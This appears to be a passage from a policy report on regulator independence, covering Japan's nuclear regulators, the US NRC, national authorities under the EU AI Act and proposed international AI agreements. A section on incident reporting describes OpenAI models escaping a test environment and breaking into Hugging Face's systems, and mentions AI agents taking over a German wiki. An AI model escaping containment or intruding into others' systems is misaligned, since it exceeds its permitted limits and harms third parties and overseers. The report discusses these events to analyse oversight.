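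The Diet, Japan's parliament, set up its own ten-member inquiry, which held 900 hours of hearings. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the inquiry found that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, amounted to "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

According to the inquiry's report, published in July 2012, the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami as high as the site's ground level could cause a total loss of power. NISA knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this but gave it no specific instructions to do so. The Nuclear Safety Commission had told operators that they did not need to plan for a long blackout, then asked them to write the justification for not doing so.

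The 2007 reviewers had much less evidence than the inquiry, which held hearings and could investigate an accident that had already happened. The reviewers came for a week as invited colleagues. They also answered a narrower question, whether NISA was independent of the energy agency. NISA might have been free of that agency's influence from day to day and still have deferred to the minister above them both, or to the power companies.

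The inquiry thought that NISA's place in the economy ministry made matters worse, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the Nuclear Safety Commission was outside the ministry and also gave way to the operators.

### The 2012 replacement

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced both bodies in September 2012. Its founding Act places it under the environment ministry but requires its chairman and four commissioners to exercise their authority independently (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012). They decide by majority vote and can issue their own regulations.

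The prime minister appoints the five commissioners with the consent of both houses of the Diet. Terms last five years, although four of the first five commissioners had terms of two or three years so that later terms would not all end at once. The prime minister may dismiss a commissioner for incapacity, breach of duty or misconduct, but only after hearing the NRA's opinion and obtaining the consent of both houses. An unpopular decision is not a ground for dismissal. But commissioners can be reappointed, which gives those who want a second term some reason to avoid offending the government.

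Nobody who works for a nuclear company or an industry association may serve on the regulator. Eco-Business' *Rules for selecting members of new nuclear regulatory organization decided* reports that in July 2012 the government also decided to exclude anyone who had worked for a nuclear operator in the previous three years or had received more than a set amount from one. The Act does not contain these extra conditions, so a later government could relax them without the Diet's approval.

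Staff face a "no-return rule". Under NISA, officials could expect to return to other posts in the economy ministry, and a strict inspector might later work for a colleague whose project the inspector had delayed. Before the new regulator opened, Sekine reported in *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency* that the rule would cover only seven senior officials out of 485 staff. But the Act's supplementary provisions (Stimson Center, *Act No. 47 for Establishment of the Nuclear Regulation Authority*, 2024) bar all staff from transferring to bodies that promote nuclear energy, with an exception for unavoidable cases in the first five years. They also direct the government to restrict later jobs that might make the public doubt an official's fairness.

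The rule does not stop people from joining the NRA from industry. The NRA had 1,064 staff in 2025, according to *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) by CNIC, a Japanese campaign group. CNIC found that some were on loan from companies that the NRA regulates or from their subcontractors, including some in the licensing departments and regional offices. These employees may not handle matters involving their own company or hold posts in which they might approve its applications. CNIC concedes that their share of the staff is "not particularly high", but says that their number has risen significantly since 2012. The problem is difficult to remove altogether because a nuclear regulator has few other places to find people who understand reactors.

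The commissioners have less protection over money. The supplementary provisions tell the government to secure funds for recruiting and training, but the Act sets no minimum budget and does not let the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) decide its own. The government proposes the budget and the Diet votes on it. The NRA's evaluation of its own work, *令和７年度原子力規制委員会年度業務計画の達成状況の評価及び次年度の取組の方向性* (2026), gives figures for one part of the budget, which covers independence, transparency and organisation. The initial allocation for that part stayed between 2.5 and 2.8 billion yen a year from 2021 to 2025. These figures do not suggest that the government is depriving the NRA of funds, though they cover only a small part of its work.

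### Later reviews and complaints

A second IAEA team visited in January 2016 and found that the NRA had shown independence and transparency but needed more technical competence as reactors prepared to restart (IAEA 2016). Japan was now doing better on independence, the second half of Article 8, than on competence, part of the first.

The inspection rules were the other main weakness. Philippe Jamet, the team's leader, called them "very complex and very rigid" and said inspectors should be able to go where they wanted at any time (Claims Journal, 2016). A Japanese regulator who had assisted the team said that the 2007 mission, before the accident, had raised the same problem and Japan had never acted on it.

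This time Japan responded. A follow-up team in January 2020 found that Japan had strengthened inspections, and inspectors were gaining the right to visit unannounced at any time, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The team still wanted better rules on workers' exposure to radiation and on the transport of radioactive material. Another full review took place in early 2026, and the IAEA sent Japan its report on 6 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026).

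Some Japanese critics think the NRA has since become too lenient. In *劣化する原子力規制* ("Deteriorating Nuclear Regulation"), a presentation for Friends of the Earth Japan, 満田 (2026) complains that the regulator meets repeatedly with an industry association but never with critical experts or citizens' groups. 満田 also objects to longer deadlines for anti-terrorism facilities. Operators used to have five years from approval of a construction plan, but in April 2026 the NRA agreed to count the five years from the start of the reactor's operation instead (Jiji Press, *Japan Eases Rule on N-Plant Antiterror Facility Deadline*, 2026).

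The industry wants further changes. Proposals published by the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF) call for longer intervals between periodic inspections where risk assessments support them, and cite an IAEA review in support of matching effort to risk. If the regulator relaxes a rule, that alone is poor evidence that the industry has captured it, because a competent regulator will sometimes find that an old rule achieves little.

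Refusing an application is better evidence of a regulator's independence than approving one. In November 2024 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) rejected an application to restart a reactor at Tsuruga because the operator could not rule out an active fault beneath it. It was the first rejection under the rules adopted after the Fukushima accident, and no minister reversed it.

### Four tests an outsider can apply

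The 2007 review went wrong partly because reviewers can call a regulator "effectively independent" without any particular fact to support it. Four narrower questions would have drawn attention to the weaknesses in NISA's position.

| Question | NISA, 2001–2012 | NRA, since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses the head? | Economy minister | Prime minister, with the consent of both houses |
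| Who sets the budget? | Economy ministry, within the national budget | Government and Diet |
| Who can overrule a decision? | Economy minister, who held the legal power | No minister; courts and new laws can |
| Where do staff come from and go? | Often to and from the rest of the ministry | No transfer to promoting bodies; some staff on loan from industry |

A foreign lawyer could answer most of this from published laws. Checking how the regulator works in practice takes longer, but there are records of whether a head left early and why, how much of its requested budget it received, which applications it refused, and where its senior officials worked after leaving. None of these proves independence. A regulator that has never refused an application may have had only good applicants, though that becomes hard to believe after many years.

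The questions also don't cover whether a government can get around an independent regulator by removing a subject from its authority. Japan had limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of 20, under the law that the NRA enforces. In 2023 the Diet moved the limit into a law that the economy ministry administers and allowed reactors to run longer by not counting some shutdown periods towards it. The NRA approved its own new rules for ageing reactors by four votes to one. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, dissented because he said no new scientific finding justified the change. The Diet was entitled to make this decision, and the NRA kept its power to stop an unsafe reactor, but outsiders should check what a regulator may decide as well as how freely it decides.

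### The American dispute

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would have passed most of these tests easily before 2025. The president nominates its five commissioners for five-year terms and the Senate confirms them. The statute lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removal.

In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit significant draft regulations to the White House for review. On 23 May he signed four orders on nuclear power. One told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. In June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, who said the president had given no cause. The White House replied that a president may remove officials who exercise presidential power.

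These steps change the answers to two of the questions. Commissioners now have reason to fear dismissal for votes the White House dislikes, and the White House can delay or change draft rules, though the commission still decides on individual licences. Because the White House has a target for nuclear capacity, it is also hard to distinguish from a body "concerned with the promotion" of nuclear energy, so its power over the commission raises a question under Article 8 as well as American law.

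The effect on safety is much less clear. *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that in February 2026 NRC staff proposed changes that could cut direct inspection hours at power stations by 38% and security inspection hours by about half. The commission approved a major overhaul of inspections the next month. Staff may have concluded on technical grounds that many of those hours added little, and the figures don't show whether they would have proposed the same cut under a different president. The NRC's own watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, evidently sees a danger. *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) lists reforming regulation "while Ensuring Regulatory Integrity" first.

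The case for more political control begins with the regulator's incentives. People blame it for an accident but rarely for a power station that was never built, so it has reason to ask for more studies. Delay keeps electricity expensive and prolongs the use of coal and gas, and voters cannot remove a commissioner who ignores these effects. The May order criticised the NRC because only two reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. High construction costs and weak demand also held back new plants, so that number overstates the NRC's responsibility, but the argument about incentives does not depend on it.

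Defenders of insulating regulators from politicians reply that politicians also have bad incentives. A minister can celebrate a new plant within one term, while the consequences of a missed hazard may arrive decades later under a different minister. At Fukushima, the regulators knew of the tsunami danger for about five years, and acting on it would have brought immediate costs and no visible benefit until the tsunami came. But insulation from politicians does not prevent capture by industry, and in Japan an inquiry created by elected politicians exposed the capture.

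Much of the disagreement concerns when politicians should intervene. A legislature can set safety goals, pay for more reviewers, impose deadlines and question commissioners in public without deciding any single application. Even with an 18-month limit, a regulator can remain independent if it may still refuse an application that has an open safety question at the deadline. Dismissing a commissioner without cause is harder to justify as a way to speed up reviews, because the remaining commissioners must then wonder whether they will lose their jobs if they refuse an application.

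## National AI authorities under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the largest test so far of asking many governments to name authorities for AI. It gave all 27 member states until 2 August 2025 to do so. More than ten months after that deadline, nine had finished naming theirs.

The Act binds member states because they belong to the EU. No state joins it separately, so it is poor evidence on whether a precondition for joining a treaty would work. It shows much more about how quickly governments name an authority when the law plainly requires one. Most of the 27 member states are rich and have experienced civil services, so governments would probably take longer under a worldwide agreement.

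### What Article 70 requires

Under Article 70, each state must have at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. Suppose a company makes a medical scanner with a built-in AI system, and an outside laboratory must test it before sale. The notifying authority decides which laboratories are competent to run these tests and monitors them afterwards. The market surveillance authority takes over once the scanner is on sale. It can demand the company's documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose fines, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. It must also accept complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach.

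A state may divide this work among several bodies, but one market surveillance authority must serve as the single point of contact for the public, the other member states and the EU. Article 70 therefore requires both a point of contact and something close to a full regulator.

Article 70 requires the authorities to work independently and without bias, and to have adequate money, staff and technical resources. It sets no minimum number of permanent staff, but requires them to understand AI technology, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws.

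Article 70(6) also requires states to report to the Commission on their authorities' finances and staff. The first reports were due by 2 August 2025 and new ones are due every two years, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025), so the next are due in August 2027. The OPCW's yearly overview has no such figures for chemical weapons authorities, so this duty could fill a gap. But the Act doesn't require states to give the public this information, and a government that had named no authority by August 2025 had no staff or budget to report.

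### Nine states out of 27

In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of single points of contact had entries for eight of the 27 states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how states implement the Act, published a fuller count on 17 June.

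| Status on 17 June 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority designated (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Partly done (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither designated (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

"Partly done" is a generous description, since Spain had an agency in place but the other 11 states had only a bill, a proposal or an announcement. At least three of the nine complete states were also late, because the laws in Finland, Italy and Slovenia took effect between October 2025 and January 2026. Norway had already chosen its point of contact, which put it ahead of six of the countries bound by the Act, even though the Act does not yet apply to it.

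Only five states both have a contact on the Commission's list and are counted as complete by the Future of Life Institute: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Slovenia. The Commission also lists contacts for Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain, though it marks Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as awaiting a final national decision. It has no entry for Denmark, Finland, Hungary or Malta, which the Institute counts as complete. Some of these gaps may reflect slow processing by the Commission, which reviews notifications before publishing them. In total, only 12 states are complete in the Institute's count or have a contact on the Commission's list.

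Denmark is the most confusing case. According to the Future of Life Institute, a Danish law that took effect on the day of the deadline made the Agency for Digital Government the notifying authority, the main market surveillance authority and the point of contact. Yet a year later the responsible ministry said it was still working on naming supervisors, according to *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) in the Danish newspaper B.T. A bill to create the supervisory system had lapsed because of the March election, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year.

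Both accounts can be true if the 2025 law covers only part of the Act. The new dispute concerned rules that began to apply on 2 August 2026, which require chatbots to identify themselves as AI and companies to label deepfakes. The Future of Life Institute also describes Italy as the first state to pass a national law implementing the Act, although Italy's law took effect two months after Denmark's. That description would make more sense if the Danish law was partial. Denmark therefore probably had authorities for some of the Act's rules and none for others. The chairman of its Data Ethics Council objected that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

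The number of complete states has probably risen since June, when Poland's lower house had just passed its bill, Germany's was going through parliament, and Greece was about to produce a draft. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November governments were comparing experiences of market surveillance at a meeting of the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act. But the problem remained when enforcement began in August. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) notes that effective enforcement will depend on states properly designating their authorities and giving them enough resources.

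### Bodies that already existed

All 27 states have met a related duty under Article 77 of the Act, which requires them to identify the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality and data protection. These bodies may request the documents that companies must keep about certain high-risk AI systems when their work requires it. States had to publish their lists by 2 November 2024, nine months before the Article 70 deadline.

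Governments could do this largely by choosing from their existing institutions. Latvia named its ombudsman and Hungary its data protection authority, while Germany and Spain each named 20 bodies. The national lists total more than 200 entries. Austria listed 19 bodies and Belgium 20, but neither had appointed an authority under Article 70, so evidently something other than sending the Commission a list of names was holding them up.

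The comparison is not quite fair, because an ombudsman who gains access to some extra documents still does the same job. A telecoms regulator that becomes a market surveillance authority for AI has to inspect products, handle complaints and impose fines in a new field, and it needs a legal basis and people who can read source code to do so.

### Why so many governments were late

Much of the delay came from the need for new law. Most of the partly finished states had chosen their authorities and were waiting for a parliament or government to confirm them. Luxembourg introduced its bill in December 2024 and had not passed it 18 months later. Germany's cabinet did not approve a bill until February 2026, half a year after the deadline, and both chambers of parliament then had to consider it. Ireland and Hungary avoided some of this work by using a statutory instrument and a government decree,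 respectively, which ministers can issue without a new act of parliament.

Many states have named an authority under the Chemical Weapons Convention without first passing a law to implement it. Article 70 of the EU AI Act does not allow this, because a market surveillance authority could not do its job without legal powers. The low EU figures are therefore more comparable to the OPCW's count of states with implementing laws than to its count of states that have named an authority.

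Legislation can't explain everything, though, because most of the six states with no authority had not yet produced a bill. Rivalry between ministries is a plausible reason, since telecoms regulators, data protection authorities and product safety agencies all have some claim to the job. The Dutch bill names ten authorities and has two of them share the coordinating role, which could equally be a compromise or a sensible division of expertise. But Ireland designated 15 bodies while many states with simpler plans were still drafting. Austria and Belgium also had obvious candidates. Austria had indicated in 2023 that a service desk at its broadcasting and telecoms regulator would eventually take on market surveillance, and Belgium's governing parties had settled on the telecoms institute.

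Cost doesn't explain the pattern well either. Cyprus, Lithuania and Malta finished before Germany, France, the Netherlands and Sweden, which have far larger budgets. A government might still delay designating an authority to put off paying for its staff, but rich countries would have had less reason to do this than poor ones.

Some governments may have been waiting for the rules to change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the digital omnibus, and the EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Greece's copyright organisation, OPI. The proposal came three months after the deadline for naming authorities, so it cannot by itself explain why states missed that deadline, but it may well have reduced the pressure to catch up. National authorities still had to enforce the transparency rules and the Act's bans on especially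 harmful practices from August 2026.

The penalty for missing the deadline was also remote. The Commission may open an infringement procedure against a state, which can end in court, but the procedure is slow and is directed at the government as a whole. Companies lose no business in the meantime, whereas Thai and Indian airlines did when foreign authorities found their countries' aviation regulators inadequate.

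### One body, fifteen bodies or a new agency

The Act leaves the structure to each government, and Cyprus, Ireland and Spain have chosen very different ones.

| | Cyprus | Ireland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance | Commissioner of Communications | 15 existing bodies | A new AI agency, with other bodies for particular sectors |
| Single point of contact | Commissioner of Communications | Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment | The AI agency |
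| Notifying authority | Commissioner of Communications | Two ministers and two regulators | A government directorate for AI, proposed in a draft law |
| Status in June 2026 | Complete | Complete | Partly done |

In Cyprus, the public and the Commission always know whom to contact, but one office has to understand AI in everything from medical equipment to recruitment. Ireland's medical regulator already knows medical equipment and can add AI to its existing inspections, but Ireland has to coordinate 15 bodies, some of which may rarely see an AI case. Although Ireland built its system from existing institutions, it still needed a new one to coordinate them, and the government planned to set up a National AI Office by 2 August 2026 that would also replace the minister as point of contact.

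Spain created its agency in 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act, and could start hiring specialists early. Three years later, Spain still did not count as complete because the designation of its notifying authority, an easier step than building the agency, depended on a draft law.

EU law gives market surveillance authorities their basic powers, which are much the same in all three countries. Each authority's practical capacity therefore depends largely on its staff and budget. The tracker and the Commission's page describe the structures but do not give staff or budget figures, which the reports under Article 70(6) should contain.

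The three structures also differ in their distance from government. Ireland's point of contact is its minister for enterprise, whose job includes helping businesses grow. In Hungary, the equivalent minister is the market surveillance authority. Such an arrangement would do badly on the tests that exposed the weakness of Japan's old nuclear regulator. Spain's agency is autonomous but belongs to the ministry for digital transformation, so it too is under a department with a stake in the industry.

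### Who supervises the most capable models

Only the Commission, through its AI Office in Brussels, enforces the rules for developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini, which can serve as the basis for many products. The national authorities supervise AI systems, meaning the products that people use. The AI Office now supervises some of these systems too, namely those from the same provider as the underlying model and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

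An international agreement on advanced AI would mostly concern the developers and models that the European Commission, rather than national authorities, supervises in the EU. The EU figures therefore show how governments respond to a duty to name AI authorities, but not whether a national authority can supervise a leading AI company. National authorities would have to do so under an agreement without a central body like the Commission.

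The AI Office gained its main powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their access to the EU market, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Companies can also be punished for refusing a request for information. A regulation of 20 July sets out how the evaluations will work, including access through a model's API (Sorainen, *European legal update*, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models may pose systemic risks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

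The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when these powers were about to begin, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the whole office had 145 staff, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The three counts of the safety unit are close enough that they could describe it at different dates.

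The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* That is more than four times the size of the 36-person unit, and more than twice the 72 people in the unit and the compliance team combined. The Commission has proposed another 38 enforcement posts, which would bring the two teams to 110 people if they received all of them. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described a team of 38 as already in place, but the official who spoke to Soares said the extra posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

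Money for new posts may not be enough to fill them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that at least two people left the office in 2025 for its better-funded British counterpart. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger enforcement, argues that the office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. This is sensible advice for any small authority, and an AI agreement could write this focus into its terms by keeping the list of covered activities short.

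### What the Hugging Face intrusion revealed

The first major test came in July 2026, shortly before the new powers took effect. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during an internal security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, reported it to the police and disclosed it publicly on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

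In *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, soon complained that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible, and that Brussels had said nothing in public. As well as posting about the intrusion, OpenAI disclosed it directly to the AI Office, according to Bastians and Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The more serious weakness in the European response is that the office may have had no legal right to be told.

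The Act requires developers of models with systemic risks to report serious incidents without undue delay. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that this duty covered the Hugging Face intrusion. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably did not, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market and the reporting duty applies to models already on it. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, which supports the first view, but the model chiefly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI had never released, which supports the second. Küsters points out that the most demanding tests of a model's abilities take place before release, so on this reading the exemption covers the period when a developer is most likely to discover something dangerous.

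Two later incidents show that reporting also depends on how companies read the rules. OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company must report it. OpenAI did file a report after its AI agents took over a German wiki, but outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, had discovered the takeover, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

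The AI Office has since followed up, and by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In an open letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain and other groups went further and called for the capacity to verify companies' claims about matters such as computing power and test results. Without that capacity, the office has limited means of checking companies' answers.

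## What AI agreements ask of states and which AI bodies exist

The EU can require its members to set up AI authorities, but no worldwide organisation can. The closest thing to a binding international rule is in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which was still not in force in December 2026. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe may also join the Convention.

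### Article 26 of the Framework Convention

Article 26 requires each party to "establish or designate one or more effective mechanisms" to oversee compliance with the treaty. These mechanisms must work "independently and impartially" and have the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". This wording is much closer to the Convention on Nuclear Safety than to the chemical weapons treaty.

Article 26 leaves almost everything else to governments. It does not list any powers or set a minimum for staff or money. A state could probably use its data protection authority, its ombudsman or several existing regulators, and if it has more than one mechanism it must help them cooperate "where practicable". A state does not have to tell the other parties which body it has chosen, so outsiders may struggle to find out which one to assess against the article's standards. The chemical weapons treaty does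 require states to name their authority, but it sets few standards for it.

An earlier draft referred to "supervisory authorities" and required them to be independent. ENNHRI and Equinet (2023), the European networks of human rights institutions and equality bodies, welcomed that requirement in a joint statement that also called for adequate resources and all the powers the authorities would need. The final text covers independence, powers and resources, but the change from "authorities" to "mechanisms" gives governments more room to rely on existing bodies.

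Article 1 gives parties further discretion. In the text published by the Council of the EU, each party's measures must be "graduated and differentiated" according to how severe and likely the harm is. This is sensible for a treaty that covers everything from welfare software to chatbots, but it also lets a government with no large AI company argue that a very small mechanism is enough.

The treaty's scope is a bigger problem for using Article 26 on advanced AI. The Convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party must address the risks but may choose how, and must declare its choice. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three such declarations. Norway will apply the Convention's main principles and obligations to private companies. The EU will do so through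 the AI Act. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", a phrase that could cover either strong or weak measures.

Parties also do not have to apply the Convention to activities that protect national security. It excludes national defence, as well as research and development unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company's largest training run takes place before release, so it may well count as research. A country's Article 26 body could therefore do its job well without ever examining the activities an agreement on advanced AI would cover.

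### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

Albania became the 21st signatory to the Convention on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May, and no other signatory had done so by late October. The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

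Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the treaty then takes effect on the first day of the next month. Even if four more signatories had ratified immediately after that October count, the treaty could not have taken effect before February 2027. Fifteen of the 21 signatories are Council of Europe members, so there are enough candidates, but none of the fifteen had ratified in the two years since the first signatures.

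The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden. Signing does not oblige it to set up an oversight mechanism, and the present administration's hostility to international control of AI makes ratification unlikely. EU states have not signed separately. For them, the EU's declaration refers to the AI Act, which requires national authorities that many governments were slow to designate.

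### Certifying countries instead of companies

Researchers have proposed much stronger agreements, which would depend on national regulators to varying degrees. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)" against international oversight standards. The proposal draws on ICAO's audits and on the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering.

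Under the plan, states would first agree on minimum standards. Each government would then regulate the developers in its own territory, and the new organisation would check whether the government's rules and enforcement met the standards. States could refuse to import goods whose supply chains "embody AI" from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them. Certification might require a country to apply both restrictions.

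A national regulator is practically necessary under this plan, because a country where nobody supervised developers would have no oversight to certify. The plan also gives governments a commercial reason to build one, and the aviation cases suggest that this kind of incentive can work. But the import ban would be much harder to operate than a limit on flights. An aircraft's airline and regulator are easy to identify, but a customs officer can't tell from a shipment of car parts whether an uncertified country's model helped to design them. Restricting chip exports would be more practical, since few companies make the most advanced chips. A government that wants neither the chips nor the trade would still lose little by remaining uncertified.

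*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, relies more explicitly on national regulators. Countries would set up AI regulators to license large training runs and large computing facilities, with an international system above them. A point of contact would not be enough, because someone must have the power to refuse a licence.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, would give international inspectors more of the work. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations. It would require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and of any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. An international technical body would track the chips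 and verify how their owners use them.

Sixteen H100s fit into two ordinary AI servers. A country with no significant AI company could therefore have dozens of covered clusters in its universities, banks and hospitals. Someone in that country would have to find them, compel their owners to register them and give foreign inspectors access. Nuclear safeguards authorities do similar work. It requires good records and a right of entry more than the ability to judge whether a new model is safe.

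These designs require different strengths from a national body. If an international organisation only certifies countries, the national regulator makes the difficult decisions about companies and needs the skill and independence to make them well. If international inspectors check the chips directly, the national body can be simpler, but an incomplete register becomes a serious weakness.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

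Governments themselves took up the idea of an international body in September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, began with the leaders of Finland and Norway. It asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

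The call is a political statement, and the word "explore" does not commit anyone to an institution. The call does not mention national authorities, although each of its requests depends on someone in each country being able to do the work. A government cannot share incident reports unless an office receives them, and mandatory testing needs a body that can enforce it. The closest the text comes to addressing this need is a request that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.

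The first signatories were the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission:

- in Europe, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- in Africa, Kenya and South Africa
- elsewhere, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

The statement stayed open for others to join. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, and by early October Uuk said 20 countries had joined Finland and Norway. Some of the difference may depend on whether the Commission was counted.

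Eight of the original 20 are EU members. By June, only three of those eight (Denmark, Finland and Ireland) had designated both kinds of authority that the AI Act requires, so a government's support for a new international institution does not guarantee that it has done its part at home.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for advanced AI, did not sign (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026). The United States opposes international oversight within a UN framework, but China does not, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

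President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (Xinhua, 2026). He said the country would watch AI closely through its Department of Justice. The heads of two leading American developers disagreed. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight. The global body that a twenty-nation coalition called for resembled one that Anthropic had proposed, according to *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026).

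Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, repeated the American objection at a Security Council meeting on AI. He saw no reason to pause development or limit it through new global structures. He argued that countries should make their own arrangements for understanding and using the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

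That argument is against an international institution and leaves room for national bodies. A government can build an office with expertise in advanced AI without joining any treaty, and it would still be useful if a treaty came later. The American position is harder to reconcile with a duty to report to an organisation abroad, or with foreigners judging whether the office is adequate.

Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the EU would keep seeking an international agreement and called for closer cooperation between national AI safety organisations. In November, Uuk reported that the EU was looking towards a global deal after the American midterm elections.

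### The Paris Declaration

A second statement, signed on 9 November 2026, does mention national authorities. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of nine countries and nine companies as signatories. Five of the nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had already signed the September call. The other four (France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) were not among its first signatories. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta or xAI.

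The signatories commit to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", and to do so "under the oversight of those authorities". A national authority therefore has two jobs, choosing the standards and supervising the companies. Because standards can be "recognized", an authority could adopt another country's standard without writing its own, which matters for small countries.

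Other commitments in the declaration would create more work for such a body. Governments and companies promise to share timely information on serious incidents, including those in which people lose control of an AI system. Governments also promise confidential channels through which employees can report systemic risks without retaliation, and employees need to know which office runs them. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

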